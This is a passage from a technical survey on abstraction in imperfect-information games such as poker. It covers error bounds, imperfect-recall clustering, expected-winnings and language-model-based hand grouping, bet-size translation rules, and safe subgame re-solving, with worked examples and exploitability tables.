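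Lanctot and colleagues had published a weaker bound in 2012. It grew with the number of information sets in the whole game, whereas Kroer and Sandholm's grows with the number of decisions that one player faces in a single play. The 2012 bound also used the largest payoff error at any end point, however unlikely. By that measure, a pair of aces is as different from a pair of kings as from a pair of twos, because in both cases some opposing hand loses to the aces but beats the other pair. Weighting the errors by probability makes aces and kings much more alike. For models with perfect recall, Kroer and Sandholm had already proved a bound in which the payoff error does not grow with the length of the game.

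These results require the solver to find an exact equilibrium, or a strategy with low regret at every information set. *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) removes this restriction. In an approximate equilibrium, a player may play badly at information sets that the opponent's strategy rarely lets them reach, so a proof that adds up regret from the end of the game does not work. The paper's proof first compares the value of the whole abstract game. If no player can gain more than ε′ by changing strategy in the abstract game, no player can gain more than ε′ plus the abstraction error by doing so in the full game. The only condition is that play in the abstract game never returns to an information set it has left.

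The 2018 framework handles deleted moves as well as merged situations. It first maps every real action to an action in the model and measures the resulting changes in payoffs and probabilities, then measures the effect of merging. Its expression for the abstraction error is exact, and inequalities arise only because the solver may not have finished. But the expression depends on the finished strategy and on a best response to it in the full game. Anyone who can compute that best response can also measure exploitability directly, so the expression is more useful for explaining a loss than for predicting one. To get a bound that does not require a best response, Kroer and Sandholm have to add assumptions about the opponents.

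### A merger that only looks free

The added assumptions concern what the other players did to reach matched histories. The earlier bounds require them to have taken the same actions at the same abstract information sets. The 2018 version has a slightly weaker requirement, that their behaviour makes the matched outcomes equally likely.

Kroer and Sandholm use a zero-sum game to show what can go wrong otherwise. Chance picks one of four deals with equal probability. Player 1 sees the deal and either stops the game or lets player 2 move. Player 2 sees only a signal, X or Y, and chooses left or right. The table gives player 2's winnings, with a payoff of 0.1 for stopping.

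| Deal | Player 2's signal | Player 1 stops | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | −0.1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | X | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | Y | 0.1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Y | −0.1 | 1 | −1 |

A model that merges X and Y has zero payoff error, because player 2's choices have the same payoffs in deal 1 as in deal 3, and the same in deal 2 as in deal 4. In one equilibrium of the model, player 2 goes left or right with equal probability. Player 1 stops in deals 1 and 4, where stopping wins 0.1, and continues in deals 2 and 3, so player 2 still loses 0.05 on average.

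In the full game, the signal now reveals the deal. When player 2 gets to move, X means deal 2 and Y means deal 3, so player 2 can choose correctly and win 1 point every time. Player 2's average rises by 0.5, from −0.05 to 0.45.

The value of the full game is 0, so player 1's strategy is exploitable for 0.45, even though the model kept all of player 1's information. As in many of the Leduc models, the weakness comes from training against an opponent who knew too little. A designer who compared only payoffs and chance probabilities would have approved the merger.

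Kroer and Sandholm acknowledge that the best methods for grouping poker hands do not satisfy the condition on opponents' behaviour. Their practical bounds therefore do not cover the abstractions in leading poker programs.

### Models that forget

Imperfect recall also makes equilibria hard to find. The problem is NP-hard even with two players and opposed interests, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Kroer and Sandholm show that an equilibrium is unnecessary if the abstraction meets their conditions. A strategy with low regret at each abstract information set is then good enough, and CFR can find one. Any remaining regret adds to the bound.

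Choosing the abstraction is also hard. Deciding whether any abstraction with a limited number of information sets achieves a given bound is NP-complete, even for one player and a tree of height two. Merging situations at a single level of the tree is easier because it becomes a clustering problem, where the distance between two situations is the error from merging them. When only the players' actions determine which situation arises, a known algorithm finds clusters whose largest internal distance is at most twice the best possible. Most clustering methods used in poker have no such guarantee.

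That algorithm requires distances to obey the triangle inequality, which holds only if the payoffs have the same scale. Ignoring scale can violate the inequality, even though multiplying all payoffs by ten does not change the best action. An example is three situations with payoffs (1, 2), (5, 11) and (10, 23). Multiplying the first by 5 gives (5, 10), which is within 1 of the second. Multiplying the second by 2 gives (10, 22), which is within 1 of the third. But multiplying the first by 10 gives (10, 20), which differs from the third by 3, more than the other two differences combined.

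Čermák and colleagues instead repair the abstraction during training. Their algorithms work with any imperfect-recall abstraction of a two-player zero-sum game, however coarse. One of them, CFR+IRA, runs CFR+ and compares its progress with the rate that theory guarantees in the full game. If progress is slower, the algorithm returns some of the missing information to the players and continues. CFR+IRA provably converges to an equilibrium of the full game. In their experiments, the final abstraction needed as little as 0.9% of the original information sets to reach the desired precision.

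This guarantee does not apply to an abstraction of fixed size, because the algorithm adds detail as needed. The abstract game also keeps every history of the original and merges only information sets, so the method reduces the memory needed to store the strategy but not the size of the game tree.

### Markov games and learned models

Many reinforcement learning environments are more like Markov games, also called stochastic games, than like poker. At each step of a Markov game, the players choose actions and receive rewards, and the current state and the actions determine the probability of each possible next state. *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Sandholm and Singh, 2012) developed a framework for abstracting both states and actions in such games with guarantees on solution quality. The framework measures errors in the rewards and in the transition probabilities separately.

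If a model of a zero-sum Markov game keeps all states and actions, the 2d argument applies directly. Suppose the game lasts H steps. In every state and for all actions, the model's reward is within r of the true one, and correcting its prediction of the next state would mean moving at most a share t of the probability. Suppose also that the total reward still to come always lies within a range of width B. One step then adds at most r + tB to the error in the expected total, so

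d = H · (r + t · B),

and the model's equilibrium strategy is exploitable for at most 2d.

For example, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, there are no other rewards, and t is 0.001. In a game of 100 steps, d is 0.1 and exploitability is at most 0.2. At 500 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative because exploitability in this game can never exceed 1. In games that give rewards at every step, B also grows with the length of the game, so the effect of transition errors can grow with the square of the length.

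The values of r and t are rarely known for learned models. Both are worst-case errors over all states and actions, whereas training usually reduces the average error on recorded play. An adversary can steer the game into states that hardly appear in the records, where the predictions may be poor, so an agent can be highly exploitable even if its model has a low average error. A bound for LAMIR would also have to account for the loss from merging information sets.

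### How tight the bounds are

Kroer and Sandholm calculated their bound for die-roll poker, in which a player can lose at most 13 chips. They merged situations only after the second roll and chose the best grouping for each number of buckets. With one or two buckets, the bound exceeded the largest payoff in the game. With eight, it was below the loss of a player who always folds, and with eleven it was zero. If situations were merged at several levels, the errors from each level would add up.

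They also ran CFR on versions with four-sided dice and correlated rolls, where merging situations with different chance probabilities does cause a loss. Even with the strongest correlation, the two players' regrets in the full game totaled only about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding. The paper describes the bound in one place as the same order of magnitude as the measured regret, and in another as up to two orders of magnitude larger. Its printed formula for the correlated dice also gives some negative probabilities at the stronger correlations, so it is unclear exactly which games they tested.

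*A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2018) included no experiments. In the NIPS reviews, one referee found the practical value of the bounds hard to judge and asked for a test of their tightness, even on artificial data. Another accepted that they were formally tighter than earlier bounds but did not know whether this made a useful difference. A third considered the main result rather trivial. These objections are fair if the framework is judged as a way to predict losses. It is more useful for identifying the opponent's behaviour as a source of error that cannot be found by comparing payoffs.

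A worst-case guarantee is hard to get in no-limit hold'em. Professionals hope to win by 50 mbb/h. The 2d bound guarantees exploitability below that margin only if the model's payoffs are accurate to within 25 mbb, which is one part in 8,000 of a stack of 200 big blinds. The bound applies only to models that don't delete or merge anything.

The bounds also cannot show whether a particular refinement will help. Splitting a bucket never increases the largest distance within it, so a bound based on these distances never rises as the model becomes more detailed. Exploitability can still rise below the bound, as it did in Leduc.

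Checking a strategy after solving the simplified game can give much sharper results. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) does this for partially observable stochastic games, which are Markov games whose players cannot see the full state. It compares an upper limit on the original game's value with a lower limit on what that strategy achieves in the original game. On graphs with five to ten vertices, the gap averaged below 1% over 100 instances. The comparison stops at ten vertices because it also requires solving the original game.

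## Which situations can be merged

The proven bounds are too loose to guide the design of a large poker abstraction. Developers instead pick a measure of similarity, merge the hands it rates as closest, and test the resulting strategy. Most use k-means clustering. They describe each hand by one or more numbers, and the algorithm places k centres among the hands. It assigns every hand to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its hands, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Each group becomes a bucket. The algorithm will find compact groups whatever numbers are used, so the buckets depend heavily on which numbers the developers choose.

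### Average strength and potential

The simplest measure for deciding which hands to merge is expected hand strength, the chance of beating a random opposing hand at showdown, averaged over the public cards still to come. Hands with equal averages can still require different play.

Suppose one public card is still to come and a fifth of the opponent's possible hands are bluffs. The player holds one of two hands. The first is a flush draw, meaning two spades with two more spades on the table. Assume it wins if the last card is a spade and loses otherwise. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are spades, so it wins about one time in five. The second is a middling pair that beats only the bluffs, whatever the last card is, so it also wins one time in five.

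The opponent now bets 100 chips into a pot of 200, so the player must pay 100 for a chance to win 300. With the pair, the player wins if the opponent was bluffing and otherwise folds to the next bet. Calling is worth 0.2 · 300 − 0.8 · 100 = −20 chips, so folding is better. With the draw, the player can bet another 250 chips when a spade arrives. The opponent calls that bet four times in five, folding only the bluffs. This adds 200 chips to the average win, so calling is worth 0.2 · 500 − 0.8 · 100 = 20 chips.

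If both hands are equally common, a player who can tell them apart calls only with the draw and earns 10 chips on average. An agent that puts them in one bucket must play them the same way, so it averages 0 whether it calls, folds or mixes the two. Merging the hands eliminates the profit even if the model separates them again after the last card.

Zinkevich and colleagues scored hands by the expected square of the chance of winning, which does separate these hands. The draw scores 0.2 and the pair scores 0.04. But a hand that always has a 45% chance of winning also scores about 0.2, and it has little in common with a draw. Potential-aware abstraction therefore compares whole distributions. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* describes the method as first grouping the hands of the last round by strength. It then describes each hand in the round before by its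 probabilities of moving into each of those groups, and so on back to the deal.

Comparing two distributions requires a distance between them, usually the earth mover's distance. This treats each distribution as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. In the example, the draw has a fifth of its earth at strength 1 and the rest at 0, while the pair has all of it at 0.2. The distance between them is 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.32, although their averages are equal. The earth mover's distance also depends on how far apart the strengths are. For three hands certain to end with strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, it is 0.1 between the first two and 0.7 between the first and the last, whereas in a bin-by-bin comparison any two of the hands are equally different. Libratus and Pluribus, the programs that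 beat top professionals at two-player and multiplayer no-limit hold'em, both used this kind of abstraction.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, measured the exploitability that results from using the average alone. They took two no-limit hold'em endgames with one card to come, grouped the hands into 50 buckets, solved the simplified game with CFR and computed an exact best response in the full endgame. Grouping by average strength gave an exploitability of 1.92% of the pot in one endgame and 5.92% in the other. Grouping by both the average and the standard deviation of future strength reduced these figures to 0.53% and 2.54%, which are reductions of 72% and 57% with the same number of buckets. Random grouping gave 13.1% and 36.7%.

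### Forgetting earlier rounds

An abstraction with perfect recall uses much of its memory to keep track of earlier rounds. With ten buckets per round, hold'em has 10,000 bucket sequences by the last round, and many of them differ only in how good the hand used to be. In limit hold'em experiments, Johanson and colleagues cut the exploitability of CFR-BR strategies by about a third by using that memory to describe the current hand instead.

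Fu and colleagues (AAMAS 2026) show that forgetting everything about earlier rounds also limits how detailed an abstraction can become. They put two hands of the last round in the same class if the hands have the same chances of winning, tying and losing. In earlier rounds, two hands share a class if they have the same probabilities of moving into each class of the next round. They prove that clustering by expected strength or by earth mover's distance can never separate two hands in the same class, however many buckets it uses. They then define a second set of classes that also records the hand's class in every earlier round. The table gives the number of classes in limit hold'em.

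| Betting round | Merging only equivalent suits | Without the past | With the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Second | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Third | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| Fourth | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

If earlier rounds are ignored, the number of classes drops sharply in the last round, even though the player has seen the most cards by then. No more cards can come, so holdings differ only in how often they win, tie and lose against the 990 possible opposing hands, and many have identical results. A developer with memory for a million buckets in that round could use only 20,687 of them. Taking just the previous round into account as well raises the number of classes to 39.8 million.

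Leduc hold'em shows how such a merger can lose useful information. A private and a public card can form nine combinations of ranks, which fall into three classes. A queen with a public jack and a jack with a public queen are in the same class, because each ties with one of the four unseen cards and loses to the other three. If the opponent raised in the first round, and does so only with queens and kings, then in both cases the opponent holds the remaining queen or one of the two kings. The player with the queen ties one time in three, while the player with the jack always loses. An agent that knows only the class has to play both hands the same way.

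Fu and colleagues measured the effect in Numeral211 hold'em, the 40-card game described earlier. The deck has no jacks, queens or kings. Each player gets one private card, and one public card is dealt before each of the second and third betting rounds. They needed a third round because forgetting barely matters in the second, where it reduces the number of classes from 2,260 to 2,250. In the third, it reduces them from 51,228 to 3,957. In the earlier comparison of these two models, exact best responses showed that the smaller one was clearly more exploitable.

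This experiment does not show that remembering the past is the best use of extra classes, because the more detailed abstraction has 13 times as many classes in the last round. That abstraction's size is also fixed. In limit hold'em, it would need more than a quarter as many classes in the last round as a lossless abstraction, so it is little help to a developer who needs a small model.

### Grouping hands by what they earn

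Every measure so far compares only cards, not betting. Suppose the public cards are the seven, nine and queen of hearts, the three of diamonds and the king of clubs. A player with the ace of hearts and the two of spades has only ace high, a weak hand. But the ace of hearts is what poker players call a blocker. No opponent can have the best possible flush without it, so the player can bluff more often than with other weak hands.

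This is an example from Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*. Their method, WEVA, groups hands by expected winnings:

1. It runs a few iterations of CFR on the full game.
2. It records each hand's expected winnings at every decision point under the resulting strategy, giving the first decision the most weight.
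3. It clusters these lists of numbers with k-means.
4. It solves the abstract game for 2,000 iterations.

Ten iterations are enough to rank the hands, though far too few to produce a good strategy. In all three test games, the ranking after ten iterations had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000. With 200 buckets in a hold'em endgame, running these ten iterations first adds about 2.7% to the computation needed to solve the abstract game.

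The first test game is a hold'em endgame in which all five public cards are known and each player may hold any of 1,081 hands. The second has two separate sets of five public cards, and each set decides half the pot. The third has 500 abstract hands with random payoffs. The table shows exploitability in thousandths, averaged over ten random instances of each game. For the hold'em endgame, these are thousandths of the pot.

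| Game | Grouping | 20 buckets | 50 buckets | 200 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold'em endgame | Chance of winning | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.89 |
| | WEVA, 10 iterations | 4.84 | 2.79 | 2.02 |
| | WEVA, 500 iterations | 5.02 | 2.44 | 1.43 |
| Two boards | Chance of winning | 9.83 | 5.64 | 1.81 |
| | WEVA, 10 iterations | 8.04 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| | WEVA, 500 iterations | 7.62 | 1.69 | 0.25 |
| Random payoffs | Chance of winning | 31.00 | 27.85 | 16.85 |
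| | WEVA, 10 iterations | 22.84 | 13.81 | 2.88 |
| | WEVA, 500 iterations | 24.17 | 14.40 | 2.84 |

In ordinary hold'em the gains are modest, because once all the cards are out, the chance of winning already captures most of what matters. In Li and Huang's table, WEVA did slightly worse than grouping by the chance of winning when it used 200 buckets and ten warm-up iterations, although they write that it beats the older measures in every setting.

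The gains are much larger in games where a single number describes a hand poorly. In the random game, 50 buckets from WEVA gave a less exploitable strategy than 200 buckets based on the chance of winning. In the two-board game, a simple ranking of hands by strength had an exploitability of 55.6 with 50 buckets, about 29 times that of WEVA with ten iterations. A measure designed for this game, which ranks each hand separately on both boards, had an exploitability of 2.72, still higher than WEVA's. Much of WEVA's success comes from including the winnings at later decisions. When Li and Huang used only a hand's winnings at the first decision, exploitability in the random game with 50 buckets was 35.5.

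These small percentages are compatible with the losses of several blinds per hand that Lisý and Bowling measured in complete no-limit programs. In an endgame, the agent knows the public cards exactly and merges only private hands. A program for the whole game usually has to merge different sets of public cards too. WEVA cannot build an abstraction for all of no-limit hold'em, because its first step runs CFR on the full game. Li and Huang suggest using WEVA for each endgame as play reaches it. WEVA also requires private information to stay fixed during play, which rules out mahjong.

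### Groupings without a game-specific evaluator

Some recent methods try to find similar situations without a solver or a formula for hand strength. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* borrows from GloVe, an older language-processing technique that gives similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The paper treats each deal or bet as a word and each recorded hand as a sentence, then clusters the deals with k-means.

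In the version of Kuhn poker with 256 cards, GloVe learned something about the order of the cards from records of play alone. The nearest neighbours of card 127 were all between 119 and 126. Strategies based on its groupings were generally less exploitable than those based on random groupings, and the gap widened as the number of groups grew. They were still more exploitable than strategies based on sorting the cards and cutting the list into equal parts. The training text was a billion hands played by an equilibrium strategy of the same game, and a developer would not have such a strategy for a game that needs abstraction. The paper suggests using records of human play instead.

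For a 13-rank version of Leduc, the paper used embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which convert the written name of a hand into numbers and require no records of play. Grouping hands by these numbers also beat random grouping but almost always did worse than ordinary hand buckets. One likely reason is that the models encode suits even where suits do not affect play. The exploitability calculations in both games are exact.

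In *Abstraction Agent*, a large language model reads the rules of a game and a description of the situation, then proposes several relevant features, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one. For each feature, it describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean. It then scores every hand in batches of 20 to 30, and a program discards redundant features and clusters the scores. The table shows exploitability as a percentage of the pot in the two endgames described earlier, averaged over ten runs with GPT-5.5.

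| Buckets | Endgame 1, average strength | Endgame 1, language model | Endgame 2, average strength | Endgame 2, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.35 | 4.37 | 10.88 | 13.59 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 5.92 | 4.83 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 1.02 |

The language model's features did worse than average strength with 20 buckets and much better with 100, where they cut exploitability by about 62%. However, average strength is a weak baseline. With 50 buckets, the average and standard deviation together gave 0.53% and 2.54%, about half the language model's figures or less. Both statistics are easy to compute in poker, so the pipeline would be most useful in games where nobody has a comparable formula. Li and Huang also applied it to Omaha poker and mahjong, but they judged those features by whether they matched known strategic ideas and did not compute exploitability.

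GPT-5.5 may have learned poker concepts from its training data, so Li and Huang invented a betting game about rovers racing over an unknown terrain. Each of the 125 possible rovers travels much further on its favourite terrain, and players learn the terrain between two rounds of betting. Grouping rovers by average distance ignores which terrain each one favours. Strategies based on GPT-5.5's groupings were 8% less exploitable than those based on average distance with five buckets, and 34% less exploitable with 30. Their differences from strategies based on both the average and standard deviation were within the margin of error. Results also depended heavily on the model. In the poker endgames with 100 buckets, the smaller Qwen-2.5-32B produced strategies 2.0 and 3.7 times as exploitable as those based on average strength.

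### Learned models and simulators

The methods above determine which situations to merge but take the rest of the game from its rules. LAMIR, Kubíček and Lisý's algorithm, also learns the rest.

For each state of public knowledge, one of LAMIR's networks generates a fixed number L of abstract situations for each player, and another matches a player's actual observations to one of them. Training moves the abstract situations closer to real ones with similar properties. Kubíček and Lisý tried three sets of properties: the legal moves, the legal moves plus the strategy the agent has learned so far, and both of these plus the player's past actions.

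The limit L keeps planning affordable. LAMIR re-solves the game at every turn, and to do so it must consider every combination of the players' possible situations. If each player chooses among at most A moves, its search tree has up to

L² · A^(2d)

nodes d steps ahead. In Oshi-Zumo, the 625 situations that public knowledge can leave open for each player make 390,625 combinations before anyone moves. A limit of 30 reduces this to 900. Beyond a set depth, a further network estimates the outcome.

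Kubíček and Lisý measured exploitability exactly in this game and in a five-card version of Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes. They trained ten agents for each setting on 100,000 games, let them plan one step ahead with the learned model, and computed the best response in the original game. They compared the agents with Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a method without planning that had produced an expert-level player of the board game Stratego. With a high enough limit, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD for all three sets of properties. They present these results as curves, without a table of values.

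In larger versions of Goofspiel, the evidence comes from matches against RNaD, with more than 100,000 games for each pair of trained agents.

| Properties used for merging | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| Learned strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

LAMIR won more than half of the games in every case, but neither set of properties was consistently better. These win rates do not show whether LAMIR is also less exploitable in the larger games.

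LAMIR's model also has no chance events, so Kubíček and Lisý expect poor abstractions in games with dice or dealt cards, however high the limit. Merging also makes the agent forget information it had earlier, and CFR is then guaranteed to converge only in some games, including Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo but not Stratego or Battleship.

A hand-written simulator of a physical environment merges situations whenever it leaves out a variable. If a driving simulator has only one value for the grip of the road, a car trained in it cannot learn to brake differently on ice, and an adversary who can choose where to meet the car may exploit this. To isolate the simulator's effect, researchers would have to train one adversary against the frozen agent in the simulator and another against it in the real environment. The first can exploit only faults that appear even in the simulator, such as those left by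 unfinished training, so any further success by the second would suggest that the simplification was responsible. Both results would be lower bounds on how exploitable the agent is, so the difference between them would only be an estimate.

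## Moves that the model leaves out

In a model that merges situations, every real situation belongs to some group, so the agent can always look up what to do. A move that the model leaves out has no entry. If the opponent bets 1.7 times the pot and the model contains only bets of one and three times the pot, the agent must treat the bet as one of the two it knows. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) explain in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* that leaving out bets is more dangerous than merging cards because the opponent can choose a bet size that the agent will misread, while nobody controls which cards come.

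### Rounding to the nearest bet

Early no-limit programs rounded each bet to a known one. Schnizlein and colleagues trace the usual rule to Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen (2008), in *A heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em poker player*. The rule compares the real bet with each known bet by dividing the smaller by the larger, and picks the known bet with the ratio closest to 1. Between known bets A and B, the agent therefore switches from one to the other at √(A · B), which is about 1.73 pots for bets of 1 and 3 pots.

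Suppose all the cards are out. The opponent holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the agent holds something in between. A bluff of x pots wins one pot if the agent folds and loses x pots if it calls, so it breaks even when the agent folds with probability

x / (1 + x).

That is half the time for a bet of 1 pot and three quarters of the time for 3 pots. An agent that has solved the model folds exactly this often, so bluffs in the model earn nothing. In the full game, the opponent can bluff with 1.75 pots. The agent treats this as 3 pots and folds 75% of the time, although it should fold only 64%. The bluff earns

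0.75 · 1 − 0.25 · 1.75 = 0.31 pots.

With the unbeatable hand, the opponent bets 1.7 pots instead. The agent treats this as a bet of 1 pot and calls half the time, when it should call 37% of the time. These calls add 0.85 pots to the opponent's average win, compared with 0.5 for a bet of 1 pot and 0.75 for a bet of 3.

Schnizlein and colleagues tried such tricks on a hold'em agent that knew only pot-size and all-in bets. The blinds were $1 and $2, and each player started every hand with $1,000. If the pot holds $4 and each player has $998 left, the threshold between the two bets is √(4 · 998), or about $63, so the agent treats a $63 bet as a $4 one. If it calls, the pot is $12 in its model but $130 in the actual game.

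The simplest opponent ignored its cards. It called until the first three public cards were out and folded if the agent then bet. Otherwise it made the largest bet that the agent would treat as pot-size, and after the next card it made the smallest bet that the agent would treat as all-in. In the agent's model this was an enormous bet into a tiny pot, so the agent folded too often. The opponent won $27.01 per hand, or 13.5 big blinds, which is 18 times what the agent would have lost by folding every hand.

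A second opponent copied the agent's own strategy and changed only the bet sizes. With its best quarter of hands, it bet the largest amount that the agent would still round to the same bet, and with the rest it bet the smallest. It won $5.42 per hand. Two more opponents used strategies solved in models with bets of 75% and 125% of the pot. The agent had to translate their bets too, but they did not choose their sizes to exploit its rounding thresholds, and they won no measurable amount. An ordinary match can therefore miss this weakness, but it is not hard to find deliberately. Schnizlein and colleagues developed a method that estimates an agent's rounding rule with high accuracy within 100 hands.

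In the earlier LBR tests, the program that merged no hands lost 2,403 mbb/h once LBR could use bets outside the program's model. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that this program also rounded bets to those in its model, so the loss reflects a poor translation rule as well as the missing bets.

### Translating at random

A fixed threshold tells the opponent exactly where to bet. Schnizlein and colleagues replaced it with a random choice between the two nearest known bets. A bet x between A and B gets the weights

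A · (B − x) / (x · (B − A)) for A, and (x − A) / (B − A) for B,

which the agent scales to add up to one. In the example, the agent now reads 1.75 pots as 1 pot 49% of the time. It folds 63% of the time overall, and the bluff loses 0.02 pots instead of winning 0.31. In the hold'em tests, the opponent that ignored its cards went from winning $27.01 per hand to losing $5.66, and the one that varied its bet sizes won $1.50 instead of $5.42.

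Schnizlein and colleagues calculated exact exploitability for eight betting models of no-limit Leduc hold'em. The table shows the results for five of them in chips per hand, averaged over both seats. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 1 chip per hand.

| Bets in the model | Rounding | Random translation |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| Pot, all-in | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Half pot, all-in | 0.96 | 0.49 |
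| Half pot, double pot, all-in | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Random translation was less exploitable than rounding in every model and in both seats. In the first two rows, adding a pot-size bet to the all-in model makes the agent less exploitable if it rounds but more exploitable if it translates at random. This adds to the earlier results on refinement, because it means that whether an extra move helps can depend on the translation rule as well as on the model.

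These weights depend only on the sizes of the bets relative to each other. They ignore the size of the pot, which matters for small bets. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the model only lets the opponent check or bet 100. Schnizlein and colleagues suggest treating a check as a bet of 1 chip. A real bet of 10 then gets equal weights, so the agent reads it as a pot-size bet half the time, and it folds to half of the bets it reads that way. An opponent who bluffs with 10 chips therefore wins 100 a quarter of the time and loses 10 otherwise, for an average profit of 17.5 chips.

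### The pseudo-harmonic mapping

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, introduced a rule that takes the pot into account. One way to derive it is to require that bluffs of any size break even. Measure all bets in pots. The agent should call a bet of x with probability 1/(1 + x), and its strategy already calls A with probability 1/(1 + A) and B with probability 1/(1 + B). If it reads x as A with probability f, the bluffer is indifferent when

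f / (1 + A) + (1 − f) / (1 + B) = 1 / (1 + x).

Solving for f gives

f = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

For a bet of 2 pots between known bets of 1 and 3, f is (1 · 2)/(2 · 3) = 1/3. The agent calls with probability 1/3 · 1/2 + 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/3. A bluff then wins 1 pot two times in three and loses 2 pots one time in three, so it breaks even on average. The rule also works for the bet of 10 chips into a pot of 100. With A = 0 and B = 1, the agent reads it as a pot-size bet 18% of the time and folds 9% of the time. The bluff again breaks even.

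Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, lists five properties that a translation rule should have:

- It always recognises a bet that is in the model.
- The probability of reading a bet as A falls as the bet moves from A towards B.
- Scaling all the amounts does not change the result.
- The probability changes smoothly with the real bet.
- It also changes smoothly with the two known bets.

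No rule that researchers had seriously proposed before satisfied all five properties. The properties don't guarantee a good rule, though, because a rule that simply weights the two known bets by distance also has them. With known bets of 1 and 99 pots, this rule treats a bet of 50 pots as 1 pot half the time, and the agent calls about a quarter of the time overall. An opponent with an unbeatable hand then wins almost 13 extra pots on average, compared with less than one against correct play. The pseudo-harmonic mapping treats this bet as 1 pot only 2% of the time.

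Sandholm reports, without giving figures, that the mapping was less exploitable than earlier rules in Leduc, Kuhn poker and a small game where one player knows who holds the better hand. The mapping also performed well against programs from the 2012 competition, and most of the leading teams adopted it. The derivation covers a single bet at the end of a hand, where the agent can only call or fold. If more betting follows, the agent still continues from a position in its model where the pot is the wrong size.

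### Why an agent cannot solve the current position alone

An agent can avoid translation by computing a new strategy during play, starting from the bet that the opponent actually made. Chess programs can do something similar on every move because the best move depends only on the position on the board. In games with hidden information, the best move also depends on what the opponent could have won in other parts of the game.

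*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 sees how a fair coin lands, then either sells the coin or plays. Player 1 gains $0.50 by selling after heads and loses $0.50 by selling after tails. If player 1 plays, player 2, who hasn't seen the coin, can either guess how it landed or forfeit. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong or if player 2 forfeits.

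Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing is then worth as much to player 1 as selling, whichever way the coin landed, and player 1 averages 0 overall. If the two selling prices were swapped, the best guessing frequencies would swap too, even though the guessing part of the game would be the same.

Suppose player 2 is an agent with a rough strategy for the whole game, which poker researchers call a blueprint. In the blueprint, player 1 plays three quarters of the time after heads and half the time after tails, so the coin shows heads in 60% of the cases where player 2 has to guess. A solver that treats this 60% as fixed will always guess heads. An opponent who expects this can average $0.75 by selling after heads and playing only after tails. Against the original blueprint, the same opponent would average only $0.50.

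Safe re-solving makes no such assumption about how the opponent reached this point. For each hand the opponent may hold, it sets a limit equal to the amount the opponent could still have won against the blueprint. To enforce these limits, the solver adds a choice at the start of the subgame, the rest of the game. The opponent receives a random hand and can either take the limit for that hand and leave, or play on. If a new strategy gives away too much against some hand, the opponent will play on with that hand, so the solver learns to defend against it. The agent can always satisfy the limits by keeping its blueprint, so re-solving never has to make it more exploitable.

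In Coin Toss, the limits are 0 after heads and $0.50 after tails. Always guessing heads would give player 1 a dollar after tails, which exceeds the $0.50 limit. One version of the method looks for the strategy that keeps player 1's payoffs as far below all the limits as possible, which is to guess heads five times in eight.

| Player 2's strategy | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Player 1's best average |
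|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Solved in isolation | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Solved with limits | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | $0.375 |
| Optimal | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | $0 |

The limits rule out the optimal strategy, which lets player 1 win $0.50 by playing after heads. Allowing this would do no harm, because player 1 can also get $0.50 by selling. Brown and Sandholm therefore raise each limit by the amount the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. If the opponent could benefit from this increase in several subgames, the agent has to divide it among them so that the total doesn't exceed what the opponent gave up.

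Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, proved that solving endgames in isolation can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, measured this effect in three reduced versions of hold'em. The agent re-solved the last betting round when play reached it. Both players could use only two bet sizes, so no bet had to be translated into a size in the agent's model. The table gives exploitability in mbb/h.

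| Game | Blueprint only | Solved in isolation | Solved with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round hold'em | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round hold'em | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three-round hold'em | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Limits on the opponent's winnings cut exploitability by more than three quarters in all three games. The isolated method reduced it even further in the first game but made the agent nearly ten times as exploitable in the second. A developer who cannot measure exploitability in the full game cannot know which result to expect.

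### DeepStack

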